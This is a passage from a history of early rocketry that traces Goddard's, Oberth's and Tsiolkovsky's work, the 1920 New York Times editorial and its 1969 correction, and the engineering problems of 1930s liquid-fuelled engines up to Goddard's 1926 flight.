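Goddard worked out his theory at Princeton in 1912 and 1913, tested powder rockets at Clark University in Massachusetts, and sent the results to the Smithsonian Institution in Washington in December 1916. The Smithsonian gave him 5,000 dollars to continue. In the preface to *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes*, Goddard (1919) says that he left the manuscript in its original form and added only the notes at the end. He wrote that since "sub-atomic energy is not available", a rocket has to use jets of gas. This ruled out Esnault-Pelterie's idea of using radium, which Goddard had probably not heard of.

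Most of the monograph concerns instruments for studying the upper air. Near the end, Goddard asked whether a rocket could leave the Earth, and how anyone would know that it had. He proposed sending flash powder to the dark side of a new moon and having it explode on impact, so that astronomers could see the light.

To find out how much powder this would take, Goddard sealed small samples in glass tubes, pumped out most of the air and set them off at night 2.24 miles away. A flash from 0.0029 grams was visible to the naked eye, and one from 0.015 grams was striking. The Moon is about 98,000 times as far away, and light weakens with the square of the distance. A telescope one foot across makes up for part of this loss by collecting about 23,000 times as much light as a pupil 2 millimetres wide. He concluded that a flash from 2.67 pounds of powder would be just visible and one from 13.82 pounds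 would be striking.

He then calculated the rocket's launch weight, assuming that the last stage would weigh four times as much as its flash powder and that the rocket had to weigh 602 pounds at sea level for every pound that escaped. The rocket would have to weigh 6,436 pounds to produce a flash that was just visible and 33,278 pounds to produce a striking one.

Both steps were optimistic. A pupil in the dark opens to about 6 millimetres, not 2, so the telescope helps less than he supposed and the powder should probably weigh about nine times as much. The figure of 602 also depends on an "effective velocity" of 7,000 feet (2.1 kilometres) per second, the exhaust velocity reduced to allow for the casing thrown away as the rocket burns. At half that velocity, even a launch from 15,000 feet would take 351,000 pounds for every pound that escaped. In a note at the end, Goddard admitted that lower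 velocities were easier to achieve and that his figures were possible limits.

He also wrote that the Moon shot was "not of obvious scientific importance", but the Smithsonian's press release drew attention to it, and newspapers picked up the story. Air & Space Magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor* describes how astonished Goddard was on 12 January 1920, the day after the release, to read on the front page of the *Boston Herald* that his rocket might hit the Moon. Clark University has collected the headlines that followed. By February, newspapers were describing a passenger flight to Mars, and people were volunteering to go.

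### The editorial and its correction

On 13 January 1920, the *New York Times* ran an unsigned editorial about Goddard under the heading "A Severe Strain on Credulity". It accepted the rocket as a practical way to carry instruments to the top of the atmosphere (reprinted in Althouse 2019, *50 years ago today, The New York Times withdrew its 1920 article*). But the writer believed that the rocket's charges would do nothing once it had left the air, because an explosion needs "something better than a vacuum against which to react" (excerpted in *A Severe Strain on the Credulity*). He added that Goddard seemed to lack the knowledge taught daily in high schools.

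The editorial writer made the same mistake as Gostkowski, who dismissed Ganswindt's spaceship in 1900. He even accused Verne of a scientific slip for having his travellers fire rockets near the Moon to change course, although Verne was right. The writer did accept that a rocket might coast to the Moon if it reached enough speed before leaving the atmosphere.

Goddard had already answered him in the monograph. He had fired the same steel chambers in air and in a tank with most of the air pumped out, and the gas left at nearly the same speed in both. At the pressure he expected 30 miles up, the speeds were slightly higher than in air. Newspapers apparently wrote about the press release on the Moon rather than these measurements.

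The newspaper corrected itself on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 left for the Moon. *Something Better than a Vacuum Against Which to React* quotes the correction's closing lines, which confirm that a rocket works in a vacuum and end with "The Times regrets the error." By then satellites had been manoeuvring in space for years.

Goddard's behaviour in the early 1920s does not fit well with the many accounts in which ridicule drove him into silence. Benningfield, for example, says in a radio script that Goddard avoided publicity after the ridicule. But in 1921 Goddard wrote *That Moon Rocket Proposition* (Goddard, 1921) for *Scientific American* to correct the public's misunderstandings, and in late 1923 he repeated to the American Association for the Advancement of Science that a rocket could reach the Moon. The historian Siddiqi (2004), in *Deep Impact*, follows Goddard's biographer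 David Clary in thinking that Goddard courted the press because he hoped it would bring him money. That seems the better reading of the early 1920s, whatever he did later.

### Oberth's book and Tsiolkovsky's reprint

Oberth submitted his work on rockets to the University of Heidelberg as a doctoral thesis, and the university refused it in 1922. According to Teitel's *Breaking the Chains of Gravity* (2015), the committee found it astonishing but ruled that it did not meet the requirements for a degree in classical physics. The Munich firm of Oldenbourg published it in June 1923, and Oberth paid for it himself, according to History of Information's *From Oberth's "The Rocket in Interplanetary Space"*.

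In his 92-page book, Oberth set out to prove that machines able to rise above the atmosphere could be built with existing technology, that they could go fast enough to stay up or leave the Earth, that they could carry people, and that under certain conditions they might make money. Nobody before him had published all four claims with supporting calculations.

Oberth's book was hard to read, with dense mathematics and complicated diagrams, and Teitel says it was not widely well received. But scientists all over Europe could read German, and Oberth told his readers that they could start building now. The Austrian writer Max Valier admired the book and offered in 1924 to help put it into plain language. In 1929 Oberth published a greatly expanded edition of more than 400 pages.

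Oberth's book had a surprising effect in Kaluga, where Tsiolkovsky lived. On 2 October 1923, the Soviet newspaper *Izvestiia* ran a short notice headed "Is Utopia Really Possible?", which reported that Oberth had shown by strict mathematics how to overcome the Earth's gravity. The anonymous writer had found the name of the American professor Goddard in the appendix to Oberth's book. The notice said that Oberth had given Goddard's work a theoretical foundation, but it did not mention Tsiolkovsky.

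According to Siddiqi, Tsiolkovsky was bitter that a newspaper in his own country was crediting foreigners with a theory he had published twenty years earlier. Within weeks he had raised money from friends and reprinted his 1903 work. The title page is dated 1924, but the first copies were printed in December 1923. In the preface his friend Alexander Chizhevsky, a young scientist, asked, "Do we always have to get from foreigners what originated in our boundless homeland". The preface had a German heading, so the two men probably also wanted readers abroad to see it.

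More reprints and new pamphlets followed, and Tsiolkovsky became famous. The reprint also settled the question of priority for anyone who could read Russian, since they could check it against the 1903 issue of *Scientific Review*.

### How independent were they?

Siddiqi uses Russian archives opened in the 1990s to show that by the mid-1920s rocket enthusiasts in different countries were reading about each other, writing to each other and reacting to each other's news. He objects to the national framing of the usual history, which presents Tsiolkovsky in Russia, Goddard in America and Oberth in Germany as lone founders, each working inside his own country.

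His best evidence concerns Goddard, who became a celebrity in the Soviet Union though he never went there. In 1924 Soviet newspapers were full of rumours that he was about to fire a rocket at the Moon. Fridrikh Tsander, an engineer in Moscow, recalled that this interest made it possible to found the Society for the Study of Interplanetary Communications that year. Goddard wrote to the society in August that he was pleased it had formed and was interested in cooperating, and Tsander read the letter aloud to a crowded hall. The excitement over Goddard also led the popular weekly *Ogonek*, which had previously covered only Tsiolkovsky's airships, to write about his space work in 1926. This was the second time in three years that news of a foreigner had made Tsiolkovsky better known at home.

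Goddard's contacts with the Soviet Union were not always friendly. In January 1926 Nikolai Rynin, an aeronautical engineer in Leningrad, asked him for a copy of his monograph. After reading it, Rynin told Goddard that it contained all the ideas Oberth had published as new. This was flattering but exaggerated, since Goddard had written about powder cartridges and mentioned liquid hydrogen and oxygen only in a note at the end, while Oberth had designed liquid-fuelled rockets in detail. In 1927 the organisers of a space exhibition in Moscow wrote that Goddard's laboratory tests had confirmed what Tsiolkovsky had worked out 35 years before. That would date the theory to 1892, eleven years before Tsiolkovsky published it. Goddard was touchy about priority and sent them no technical material.

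All of this happened after the founding texts were in print, and Siddiqi accepts that the three men did their first theoretical work independently. His argument changes the history of how the idea spread more than how it was discovered. The differences in method also support independence, because people who copy a derivation usually keep its starting point. Goddard began with the problem of the smallest launch mass. Kondratyuk began with the energy in a gram of propellant and asked how it divides between the gas and the rocket.

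Kondratyuk's independence is the hardest to judge. He worked as a labourer and mechanic, far from any university, and published *The Conquest of Interplanetary Space* in Novosibirsk in 1929, when Soviet newspapers had been writing about Tsiolkovsky, Goddard and Oberth for more than five years. Only his earlier manuscript could show that he worked out the theory independently. Melkumov warns that because Kondratyuk never published it, nobody can be completely sure that it dates from 1918–19 or that every idea in it was his own.

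The letters and newspaper reports spread names and enthusiasm but very little technical knowledge. In 1935 Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, who sponsored the Soviet army's rocket work, asked for intelligence on Goddard and admitted that his best source was an article from 1932. Siddiqi searched the archives of the main Soviet rocket institute of the 1930s and found that its engineers knew almost nothing technical about foreign rockets. In 1940 the engineer in charge of the institute's liquid-fuelled missiles reported that he had no information on long-range missiles in Germany or America.

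## The engineering problems: heat, propellant feed and steering

Engineers who accepted the rocket equation still had to build an engine that did not melt and tanks that were not too heavy, and find a way to keep the rocket pointed upward. Because little technical knowledge crossed borders, engineers in America, Germany and the Soviet Union often worked on the same problem separately, and some solved it years after others had.

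### Keeping the engine from melting

Gasoline or alcohol burning in liquid oxygen reaches roughly 3,000 °C. Steel melts at about 1,500 °C, copper at 1,085 °C and aluminium at 660 °C. The gas in a car engine is nearly as hot for a moment, but a fresh charge of fuel and air cools the cylinder between explosions, whereas a rocket engine burns continuously.

The wall of a small engine of the period might plausibly have absorbed 3 million watts of heat per square metre. At that rate, a steel wall 3 millimetres thick would reach its melting point in about seven seconds, because each square metre weighs about 24 kilograms and takes about 21 million joules to heat that far. The throat, the narrowest part of the nozzle, usually fails first, because the gas there is both dense and fast. In 1938 the tiny motors of the American Rocket Society, the leading amateur group in the United States, still overheated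 and sometimes exploded after only seconds, according to Air & Space's *Jimmy Wyld, the Young Genius Who Jump-Started the U.S. Rocket Business*.

The simplest remedy was to line the chamber with a ceramic. Leonid Dushkin and his colleagues in Moscow lined their 12-K engine, which burned alcohol in liquid oxygen, with oxides of aluminium and magnesium. These melt at about 2,050 and 2,850 °C. On the test stand in 1935 and 1936, the engine gave 300 kilograms of thrust (enough force to hold up 300 kilograms) for a minute at a time with no other cooling. But a lining only slows the heat, and it is heavy. Gatland (1945) reports in *Rocket Propulsion* that an American motor Alfred Africano built with a ceramic lining weighed 23.5 pounds, including 8.5 pounds for the liner.

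The Soviet volunteers of GIRD, the Group for the Study of Reactive Motion, used fuel to line the chamber of their 09 engine of 1933. They packed thickened gasoline between the chamber wall and a central pipe. The fuel burned outward from the pipe in layers, so it shielded the wall until the burn was nearly over, but the engine could run only as long as this lining lasted. RussianSpaceWeb, a site on the history of Soviet spaceflight, gives a thrust of 25 to 33 kilograms and a burn of 15 seconds.

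The VfR in Berlin surrounded its later motors with water. If two per cent of the heat of combustion reaches the wall, an engine with 60 kilograms of thrust puts about 60,000 joules into the water every second, enough to bring a kilogram of water from 20 °C to the boil in about six seconds. Steam carries away heat much less well than water, so the metal can burn through wherever steam collects. Carrying more water delays boiling but adds weight that produces no thrust.

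The copper chamber of the society's first small rocket, the Mirak, sat in the bottom of the oxygen tank so that the liquid oxygen would cool it. This was dangerous because the heat boiled the oxygen and raised the pressure in the tank. The first Mirak blew up just after ignition on 7 September 1930 (Winter 1983).

Goddard protected his chambers with a curtain of fuel. He sprayed gasoline in at an angle so that it swirled around the inside of the wall, and the evaporating film kept a cooler layer of gas between the flame and the metal. A curtain needs no second wall, so the engine stays very light. But much of the gasoline in the curtain does not burn properly, which lowers the exhaust velocity.

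Goddard's *Liquid-Propellant Rocket Development* (1936) reported the performance of his chamber without explaining how he cooled it. The chamber was 5¾ inches (15 centimetres) across and weighed 5 pounds. It produced up to 289 pounds (131 kilograms) of thrust, usually ran for more than 20 seconds, and was reusable.

### Regenerative cooling and Wyld's motor

In regenerative cooling, one of the propellants flows around the engine wall and then into the chamber, where it burns. The coolant adds no weight, because the rocket has to carry it anyway, and the heat it picks up goes back into the flame. In 1903 Tsiolkovsky had suggested cooling an engine with its own propellant, but making this work in a small engine was much harder.

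Alcohol and oxygen release about 8 million joules per kilogram of mixture. If two per cent of this enters the wall, the alcohol cooling it has to absorb 160,000 joules for every kilogram of mixture burned. Alcohol makes up about two-fifths of the mixture, so each kilogram of alcohol takes in 400,000 joules and warms by about 130 degrees. At ordinary pressure it would boil at 78 °C, but at 20 atmospheres it stays liquid up to about 180 °C. If twice as much heat entered the wall, the alcohol would boil in the cooling jacket and the wall would probably fail.

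Large engines are easier to cool this way, because a wide chamber has less wall area for each kilogram of propellant that flows through it. Goddard found in his tests of 1930 to 1932 that larger chambers worked better than smaller ones. Amateurs could afford only tiny motors, which were the hardest to cool.

James Wyld, a mechanical engineer and member of the American Rocket Society, designed his motor in late 1935 or early 1936. He calculated the heat flow, then built the motor on a small lathe in his New York apartment. It weighed about two pounds. Alcohol ran through a jacket around the chamber before entering it and mixing with liquid oxygen, and a spark plug lit the mixture. According to Google Arts & Culture, which shows a replica, the fuel burned better because the jacket had preheated it.

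He first fired it on 10 December 1938 in New Rochelle, near New York, in a static test, with the engine held down on a stand. A yellow flame some eight feet long shot out. When the members examined the motor afterwards, they could not tell that it had been fired. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission gives its thrust as 90 pounds (41 kilograms), and the run lasted about 13 seconds. In the summer of 1941 the motor reached 135 pounds (61 kilograms) and ran for 45 seconds. This thrust was about 67 times the motor's weight, compared with 58 times for Goddard's chamber.

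Goddard had tested an engine cooled this way in 1923 and dropped the idea, although Darling's *Wyld, James Hart (1913–1953)* credits Wyld with the first. Harry Bull, another American, cooled a motor's nozzle this way in 1933, and Eugen Sänger cooled small engines with their own fuel in Vienna. Paul Heylandt's company, which made liquid oxygen, built an engine with a double wall for cooling under a 1931 contract from the German army. It gave only 20 kilograms of thrust and weighed 181 kilograms with its tanks, so it could have lifted only about a ninth of its own weight. Wyld's motor was light enough to fly and survived its tests intact, and in December 1941 he and three other members founded a company to sell it.

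### Lighting the engine

A powder rocket needs only a fuse to light it, but in a liquid-fuelled engine the two liquids have to enter the chamber in the right order with a flame already present. If they collect there before they ignite, they form a powerful explosive. If an engine that burns 200 grams a second lights half a second late, the 100 grams of gasoline and oxygen in the chamber hold about a million joules, as much as a quarter of a kilogram of TNT.

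Rudolf Nebel, who helped build the Mirak, recalled that he and his colleagues took quite a while to find a safe starting sequence. They first raised the pressure to ten atmospheres, then opened the fuel valve and lit the fuel, and added the oxygen last. They watched in a large mirror from behind a pile of straw. Their first test produced 400 grams of thrust, and later ones reached 3.5 kilograms. Nebel often embellished his stories, but he had little reason to invent such low figures.

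Goddard's igniter in 1926 was a small charge of match heads and black powder. According to Nordling's *World's First Liquid-Fueled Rocket Launch*, an assistant heated it from outside with a blowtorch on a long pole. Explosions remained common, and one killed Max Valier in May 1930 while he worked on an engine for a rocket car.

### Why the exhaust was slow

Once an engine was running, the next problem was burning the propellant before it left the chamber. The 12-K engine's 2-litre chamber held less than 3 grams of hot gas at 15 atmospheres. About 1.4 kilograms of propellant passed through every second, so the gas stayed in the chamber for about two thousandths of a second. In that time the liquids had to break into droplets, evaporate, mix and burn. This is the job of the injector, the set of holes or spray nozzles through which the propellants enter. If it mixes them badly, fuel leaves unburned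 and hot streaks strike the wall.

Oberth's cone-jet motor, named for the shape of its chamber, shows how much propellant an early engine could waste. In an official test on 23 July 1930, it ran for 90 seconds with a thrust of about 7 kilograms and used 6 kilograms of liquid oxygen and 1 kilogram of gasoline. Dividing the thrust by the mass of propellant used each second gives an exhaust velocity of about 0.9 kilometres per second. A kilogram of gasoline needs only about 3.5 kilograms of oxygen to burn completely, so at least 2.5 kilograms of oxygen went through the engine unused.

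Even a perfect injector could not have brought the exhaust velocity far above 2 kilometres per second in these engines, because the pressure in the chamber was too low. For an ideal nozzle, the exhaust velocity v is given by

v² = [2γ/(γ − 1)] × (RT/M) × [1 − (pₑ/p)^((γ−1)/γ)],

where T is the temperature in the chamber, M is the mass of a mole of the gas, R is the gas constant, p is the chamber pressure and pₑ is the pressure at the nozzle exit. The number γ describes how the gas cools as it expands, and for these exhausts it is about 1.2. Hot, light gas leaves fastest, which is why Tsiolkovsky and Oberth wanted hydrogen. For alcohol and oxygen, T is about 3,000 kelvin and M about 0.023 kilograms. With the exit at sea-level pressure, a chamber at 10 atmospheres gives at most 2.0 kilometres per second, one at 15 atmospheres 2.2, and one at 50 atmospheres 2.5.

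The engines of the 1930s mostly ran at 10 to 20 atmospheres. These were some of the results:

| Engine | Year | Propellants | Thrust (kg) | Exhaust velocity (km/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oberth's cone-jet | 1930 | Gasoline, liquid oxygen | 7 | 0.9 |
| Goddard's flight motor | 1930–32 | Gasoline, liquid oxygen | up to 131 | over 1.5 |
| GIRD's 09 | 1933 | Thickened gasoline, liquid oxygen | 25–33 | 1.6 |
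| Dushkin's 12-K | 1935–36 | Alcohol, liquid oxygen | 300 | 2.1 |
| Glushko's ORM-65 | 1936 | Kerosene, nitric acid | 50–175 | 2.1 |

Goddard's figure is probably low. He could not measure exactly how much liquid the engine used, so he assumed the largest likely amount. But the 12-K was already close to the limit for its pressure, and better mixing could have added very little.

Goddard had measured a faster exhaust before he turned to liquids. In the experiments he reported in 1919, the gas from smokeless powder left thick steel chambers at up to about 2.4 kilometres per second. But the pressure in those chambers was far higher, and no rocket could have lifted walls that thick around its whole supply of propellant.

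### Oxygen or nitric acid

Liquid oxygen is a strong oxidizer, but it boils at minus 183 °C, so a fuelled rocket loses oxygen while it waits to launch, and frost jams its valves. Valentin Glushko joined the GDL, the Soviet military's rocket laboratory in Leningrad, in 1929 and looked for an oxidizer that soldiers could store. According to KPI, the technical university in Kyiv, the oxidizers he studied in 1930 included nitric acid, hydrogen peroxide and tetranitromethane. He settled on nitric acid with kerosene.

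Nitric acid is liquid at ordinary temperatures and a third denser than liquid oxygen, so it needs smaller tanks. It also burns with a cooler flame. However, only about 63 per cent of its mass is oxygen available for burning, and the rest is nitrogen and water that the rocket has to carry. Kerosene and nitric acid release about 6 million joules per kilogram, compared with nearly 10 million for kerosene and liquid oxygen. In theory this lowers the exhaust velocity by roughly a tenth. In the engines of the 1930s the difference was hardly noticeable, judging by the matching figures for the 12-K and the ORM-65.

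Glushko's first design, the ORM-1 ("experimental rocket motor") of 1930, was a water-cooled engine meant to produce 20 kilograms of thrust, according to RussianSpaceWeb. By 1933 the ORM-52 produced up to 300 kilograms. The ORM-65 of 1936 could vary its thrust between 50 and 175 kilograms, which suited it to aircraft and winged missiles. In these later engines the acid cooled the nozzle on its way to the chamber. A kerosene engine uses about five kilograms of acid for each kilogram of fuel, so there was plenty for cooling.

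Starting was the weak point of acid engines. In 1931 Glushko proposed chemical ignition, using a fuel that ignites on contact with the acid, without a flame. Kerosene does not do this by itself, so a kerosene engine needs a starting fuel or a powder charge. Several acid engines still exploded on starting. In 1937 and 1938 engineers at the RNII, the Moscow institute that had absorbed Glushko's laboratory, fired a small water-cooled engine with interchangeable injectors and nozzles to find out why. They concluded that an engine should start on a small, measured flow of propellant, and that the speed of the coolant should vary along the wall according to how hot each part became.

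### Forcing the propellant in

The propellant has to enter the chamber against the pressure of the gas inside it. The 12-K ran at 15 atmospheres and needed 25 in its feed lines. The easiest way to feed the propellant is to pressurize the tank with compressed gas, but then the whole tank has to be strong enough to hold that pressure.

The wall of a cylindrical tank of radius r holding a pressure p must be pr/σ thick, where σ is the stress the metal can safely bear. The wall's mass per cubic metre of contents is then 2pρ/σ, where ρ is the density of the metal. The radius cancels out, so a bigger tank is no lighter in proportion to its contents.

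Tanks for 100 kilograms of propellant, which fill about 100 litres, need 0.4 kilograms of metal for every atmosphere of pressure if they are made of a strong steel that can bear 400 million pascals. The bottle of compressed gas needs at least as much metal again, because a smaller bottle holds the gas at a higher pressure and needs a proportionally thicker wall. With the gas and the fittings, the total is about one kilogram per atmosphere.

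If the engine, hull and payload weigh another 10 kilograms, and the feed pressure is always 10 atmospheres above the chamber pressure, the results are:

| Chamber pressure (atm) | Ideal exhaust velocity (km/s) | Tanks, bottle and gas (kg) | Mass ratio | Delta-v (km/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.75 | 15 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 2.04 | 20 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 2.17 | 25 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 2.37 | 40 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
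| 50 | 2.50 | 60 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Higher pressure makes the exhaust faster, but above about 10 atmospheres the extra metal takes away more speed than the faster exhaust adds. Gas feed therefore kept both the exhaust speed and the mass ratio low.

Pumps avoid this, since the tanks then need only enough strength to hold their contents. But pushing 100 litres against 25 atmospheres in 30 seconds takes about 11 horsepower, or more than 20 with an inefficient pump. Small aeroplane engines of the period weighed more than a kilogram per horsepower, so an engine to drive the pumps would have cancelled the weight saving.

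On 1 November 1923 Goddard ran a motor on a stand, with propellant pumps that were part of the rocket. On 6 December 1925 a rocket with pumps barely lifted its own weight. In *March 16, 1926*, Goddard (1926) concluded that he had solved the pumping, but that so small a rocket could not carry the machinery. He took out the pumps and went back to gas pressure, and his rocket flew three months later.

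That rocket used its own oxygen as the pressurizing gas. The University of Florida's *One Hundred Years Ago* describes an outside bottle of oxygen that supplied pressure through a hose for the start, and a small alcohol lamp under the oxygen tank that evaporated enough oxygen to keep the pressure up in flight. GIRD's 09 also relied on the pressure of its evaporating oxygen. This method avoids carrying a heavy gas bottle, but the pressure depends on the heat supply. From 1932 Goddard also tried carrying liquid nitrogen and turning it into gas on board, since a liquid takes up far less room than compressed gas.

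Some groups gave up on liquid propellants because of this machinery. According to the editors who reprinted Goddard's report, the British Interplanetary Society decided that pumps and cooling were too complex and expensive to develop, so it designed its 1939 Moon ship to use solid fuel. The German army's A-4 missile, later known as the V-2, drove its pumps with a small steam turbine, which gives far more power for its weight than a piston engine.

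### Keeping the rocket upright

Goddard put the engine of his 1926 rocket at the top, with the tanks hanging below it. Putting the engine in front does not keep a rocket straight. A horse keeps pulling along the road when its cart swings sideways, but an engine fixed to a rocket tilts with it, so the thrust always points along the rocket's axis and never pushes it back to the vertical. Goddard explained this in his 1936 report and concluded that the tail is the best place for the engine, because no part of the rocket then sits in the exhaust.

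A small error in the direction of thrust can quickly tilt a rocket off course. A VfR rocket that Nebel and his colleagues demonstrated to the German army in 1932 was 3.6 metres long, weighed about 20 kilograms and had a thrust of about 60 kilograms. If the thrust of such a rocket passes 5 millimetres to one side of its centre of gravity and nothing corrects the error, the rocket tilts by about 16 degrees in two seconds and 35 degrees in three. The rocket in the demonstration rose about 30 metres, swerved until it was flying level and crashed in a forest.

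Fins behind the centre of gravity correct such errors once a rocket is moving fast, because the air pushes the tail back into line. But fins turn the nose into the oncoming air, so at low speed a side wind can steer the rocket off course. A rocket that accelerates at 5 metres per second squared leaves a 60-foot tower, the height of Goddard's, at about 13.5 metres per second. In a side wind of 5 metres per second, the air then meets it from 20 degrees off the vertical. At ten times the speed the angle is only 2 degrees. Heavily loaded rockets start slowly, so Goddard called large fixed fins "worse than useless" at that stage.

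He steered with vanes, small plates that moved into the exhaust and deflected it. The exhaust is fast from the first moment, so the vanes work even when the rocket is barely moving. A gyroscope controlled them. Its spinning wheel, held in free mountings, kept pointing the same way however the rocket turned. When the rocket's axis strayed from that direction, gas pressure pushed vanes into the exhaust to correct it.

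Goddard first flew this system on 19 April 1932. Clark University's *The Goddard Rocket Researches* records eight vanes, four in the exhaust and four in the air flowing past the rocket, and a flight of 135 feet (41 metres) that lasted 5 seconds. The vanes were too small, but when Goddard's team recovered the rocket, the two that should have turned it back to the vertical were warmer than the others, so the gyroscope had operated the correct ones.

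When Goddard resumed flying in 1934, he tried a pendulum first because it was easier to build. He thought it would work for the first few hundred feet, while the acceleration was small, and he reported signs that it had moved the vanes during that stretch. The rocket then rose to about 1,000 feet, flew level and landed 11,000 feet from the tower. A pendulum is an even worse guide than he supposed. Gravity accelerates the rocket and the pendulum equally, so the pendulum responds only to the other forces on the rocket. When nearly all of that force is thrust, the pendulum lines up with the rocket's axis, whichever way the rocket is leaning. The British society's 1939 design also relied on a pendulum.

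Goddard went back to the gyroscope in March 1935 and set it to act when the rocket leaned 10 degrees. After some adjustment, his rockets stayed roughly vertical while the engine ran, though they swung 10 to 30 degrees to each side every second or two. On 31 May 1935 one reached 7,500 feet (2.3 kilometres).

This was good enough for a rocket that only had to go up. Reaching orbit takes much more precise steering, because a satellite has to end up flying almost exactly level. If a rocket releases it 200 kilometres up at the right speed for a circular orbit, but one degree off the horizontal, the lowest point of its orbit will be only about 85 kilometres up, where the air is thick enough to bring it down.

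### Metals, oxygen and instruments

All of these solutions depended on products of other industries. Duralumin, a hardened aluminium alloy developed before the First World War, is about as strong as ordinary steel at a third of the weight, and aluminium stays tough at the temperature of liquid oxygen, where ordinary steel turns brittle. But the heat of welding destroys much of duralumin's strength, and a tank or cooling jacket must not leak, so rocket builders needed skilled welders as well as good alloys. Winter relates that Nebel persuaded a Siemens director to give him a large quantity of welding wire, which he traded to a workshop for the labour of a skilled welder.

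Liquid oxygen was fairly easy for rocket builders to get because factories already used oxygen for welding and cutting metal. Nebel fetched it by car from a nearby town, and a container lasted his group almost a week. Nordling thinks Goddard bought his from a commercial supplier, probably the Linde company, which had sold liquid oxygen from its plant in Buffalo since 1907. In 1903, Tsiolkovsky would have had trouble finding more than a laboratory supply.

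Poor measurement held the amateurs back more. To find the exhaust velocity, an experimenter has to know the thrust and how much propellant the engine used. Without both, nobody can tell whether a new injector is better than the old one. Goddard's test stand in New Mexico held the rocket down with steel barrels of water, weighing up to about 2,000 pounds, on a strong spring, and a pen recorded the thrust on a clockwork drum. He found that the thrust varied by less than 5 per cent during a run, but he still had to estimate how much propellant the engine had used.

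In 1932 Captain Walter Dornberger and two other German army officers visited the VfR and asked for curves of thrust against time, rates of fuel use, mixtures and temperatures, which the society could not supply. By the spring of 1933 it could record thrust and fuel use, but it had no temperature readings and only poor pressure figures. The American Robert Truax tested a fuel-cooled motor in 1938 but could not measure its fuel consumption, according to Gatland.

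People near a test stand also needed protection. In 1926 Goddard sheltered behind a wooden door. By 1931 he could fire a rocket from a sandbagged shelter 1,000 feet away, on open land that a foundation was paying for. The American Rocket Society had less than $50 in its treasury in 1938 and moved its test stand on a cart. Wyld had trouble keeping a job, and his motor was not tested again for two and a half years.

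## Goddard's rockets, from Worcester to Roswell

Robert Goddard began testing rockets in 1915, while he was a physicist at Clark University in Worcester, Massachusetts, and worked on them until he died in 1945. His wife, Esther, and a few mechanics helped him, and a series of grants funded the work. He found workable ways to cool, feed and steer a liquid-fuelled rocket, but none of his rockets climbed higher than about 9,000 feet (2.7 kilometres).

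### Powder, 1915–18

Goddard started with powder even though he had plans for liquid-fuelled engines by 1909. Launius and Coopersmith (2025), in *The origins of liquid fueled rockets*, write that by 1908 he had ruled out solid fuels for launching payloads. He cannot have ruled them out for good, because in his 1919 monograph he called smokeless powder an "ideal substance" and calculated that powder rockets could escape the Earth. Powder was much easier to start with, since it needs no tanks, valves or cold liquids.

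Goddard first measured the efficiency of ordinary rockets, meaning the share of the powder's heat energy that becomes motion of the gas. To calculate it he needed the speed of the gas, which leaves too fast to time directly, so he measured the rocket's recoil. The gas and the chamber carry equal momentum in opposite directions, so if a 2-kilogram chamber burns 10 grams of powder and recoils at 5 metres per second, the gas must have left at about 1,000 metres per second. Ordinary rockets were 2 per cent efficient.

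He then fired dense smokeless powder in thick steel chambers with a smooth, tapered nozzle, like those Gustaf de Laval had used in his steam turbines. Gas in such a nozzle keeps expanding and speeding up on its way out, whereas gas leaving a plain hole spreads sideways. The best efficiency rose to over 64 per cent, and the exhaust velocity from about 1,000 feet per second to just under 8,000 (2.4 kilometres per second). Gas moving eight times as fast carries 64 times the energy per kilogram, but the efficiency rose only 32-fold because smokeless powder also holds about twice as much heat as the powder in ordinary rockets. The chambers did about as well in a vacuum.

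A faster exhaust greatly reduces the launch mass. Goddard calculated that a rocket would have to weigh between 3.6 and 12.6 pounds at launch to raise one pound to 35 miles, and between 9.8 and 89.6 pounds to raise it to 232 miles. The larger number in each range is roughly the square of the smaller, as expected if the exhaust velocity is halved. He wrote that with an ordinary signal rocket, the masses would be about these figures raised to the 27th power. For the smallest figure, 3.6 pounds, that is about 500 billion tonnes.

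A heavy steel chamber could not fly with only one charge in it, so Goddard planned to feed cartridges into it one after another, as in a machine gun. He thought this "self-evidently operative" and did no experiments on it before he submitted his manuscript in December 1916, but it turned out to be the hard part. The Smithsonian Institution's $5,000 paid for work on the mechanism from 1917, first at Worcester Polytechnic Institute and then, from June 1918, at the Mount Wilson Observatory in California, where he was working for the army. He also developed simpler military rockets there, including a forerunner of the bazooka, but the repeating rocket never became a useful machine.

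### Liquids and the first flight

Liquids can flow steadily into a small chamber at moderate pressure, so they can replace the cartridge mechanism. Goddard also wrote that they hold several times as much energy as powder. That is roughly right for gunpowder, but gasoline and liquid oxygen hold only about twice as much as smokeless powder. From 1920 to 1922 he tested ether, liquid propane and gasoline with liquid oxygen in his spare time, on a grant from his university. He expected liquid methane to give the most heat of any fuel he could reasonably handle, but chose gasoline because it was more practical. The Smithsonian then supported most of his work until 1930.

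By late 1925 Goddard had spent years on pumps, his money was uncertain, and he needed a flight. On 6 December a rocket with pumps barely lifted its own weight on the test stand, and he decided that pumps belonged in larger rockets. Clark University's Goddard archive uses his diary and reports to correct the many accounts that say he had already removed the pumps and that this made the lift possible. His 1936 report may have encouraged the mistake, because it dates his return to gas pressure to December 1925 and leaves out the test on the 6th. The archive describes the simplified, pressure-fed rocket as having little practical value for later work, and Goddard went back to pumps in 1938.

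On 16 March 1926, a clear and fairly calm day, Goddard and his assistant Henry Sachs went to the Ward farm in Auburn, near Worcester, owned by a relative he called Aunt Effie. Goddard's wife, Esther, brought a film camera, and his colleague Percy Roope also came. Sachs lit the engine and Goddard pulled the release, but the rocket was still too heavy for its thrust to lift. It roared in its frame until it had burned enough propellant to rise, and by then part of the nozzle had burned away too.

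Goddard wrote in his diary the next day that the rocket rose "slowly until it cleared the frame, and then at express-train speed". It curved to the left and hit the ice and snow while still moving fast. The lack of smoke, the small flame and the fairly quiet roar surprised him. Esther's film had run out during the delay, so no pictures of the flight exist.

The rocket reached a height of 41 feet and landed 184 feet from the frame after 2.5 seconds. In 1936 Goddard gave the distance travelled as 184 feet and the speed as about 60 miles per hour, but 184 feet in 2.5 seconds is only 50 miles per hour. The figure of 60 fits the curved path, which was 220 feet long according to the archive.

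The rocket performed poorly compared with a ship's signal rocket, which could travel a quarter of a mile. But this was the first time an engine burning two liquids had lifted itself and its tanks into the air. Goddard reported the flight to the Smithsonian on 5 May 1926 and did not tell the public until 1936.

### The 1929 flight and the Guggenheims

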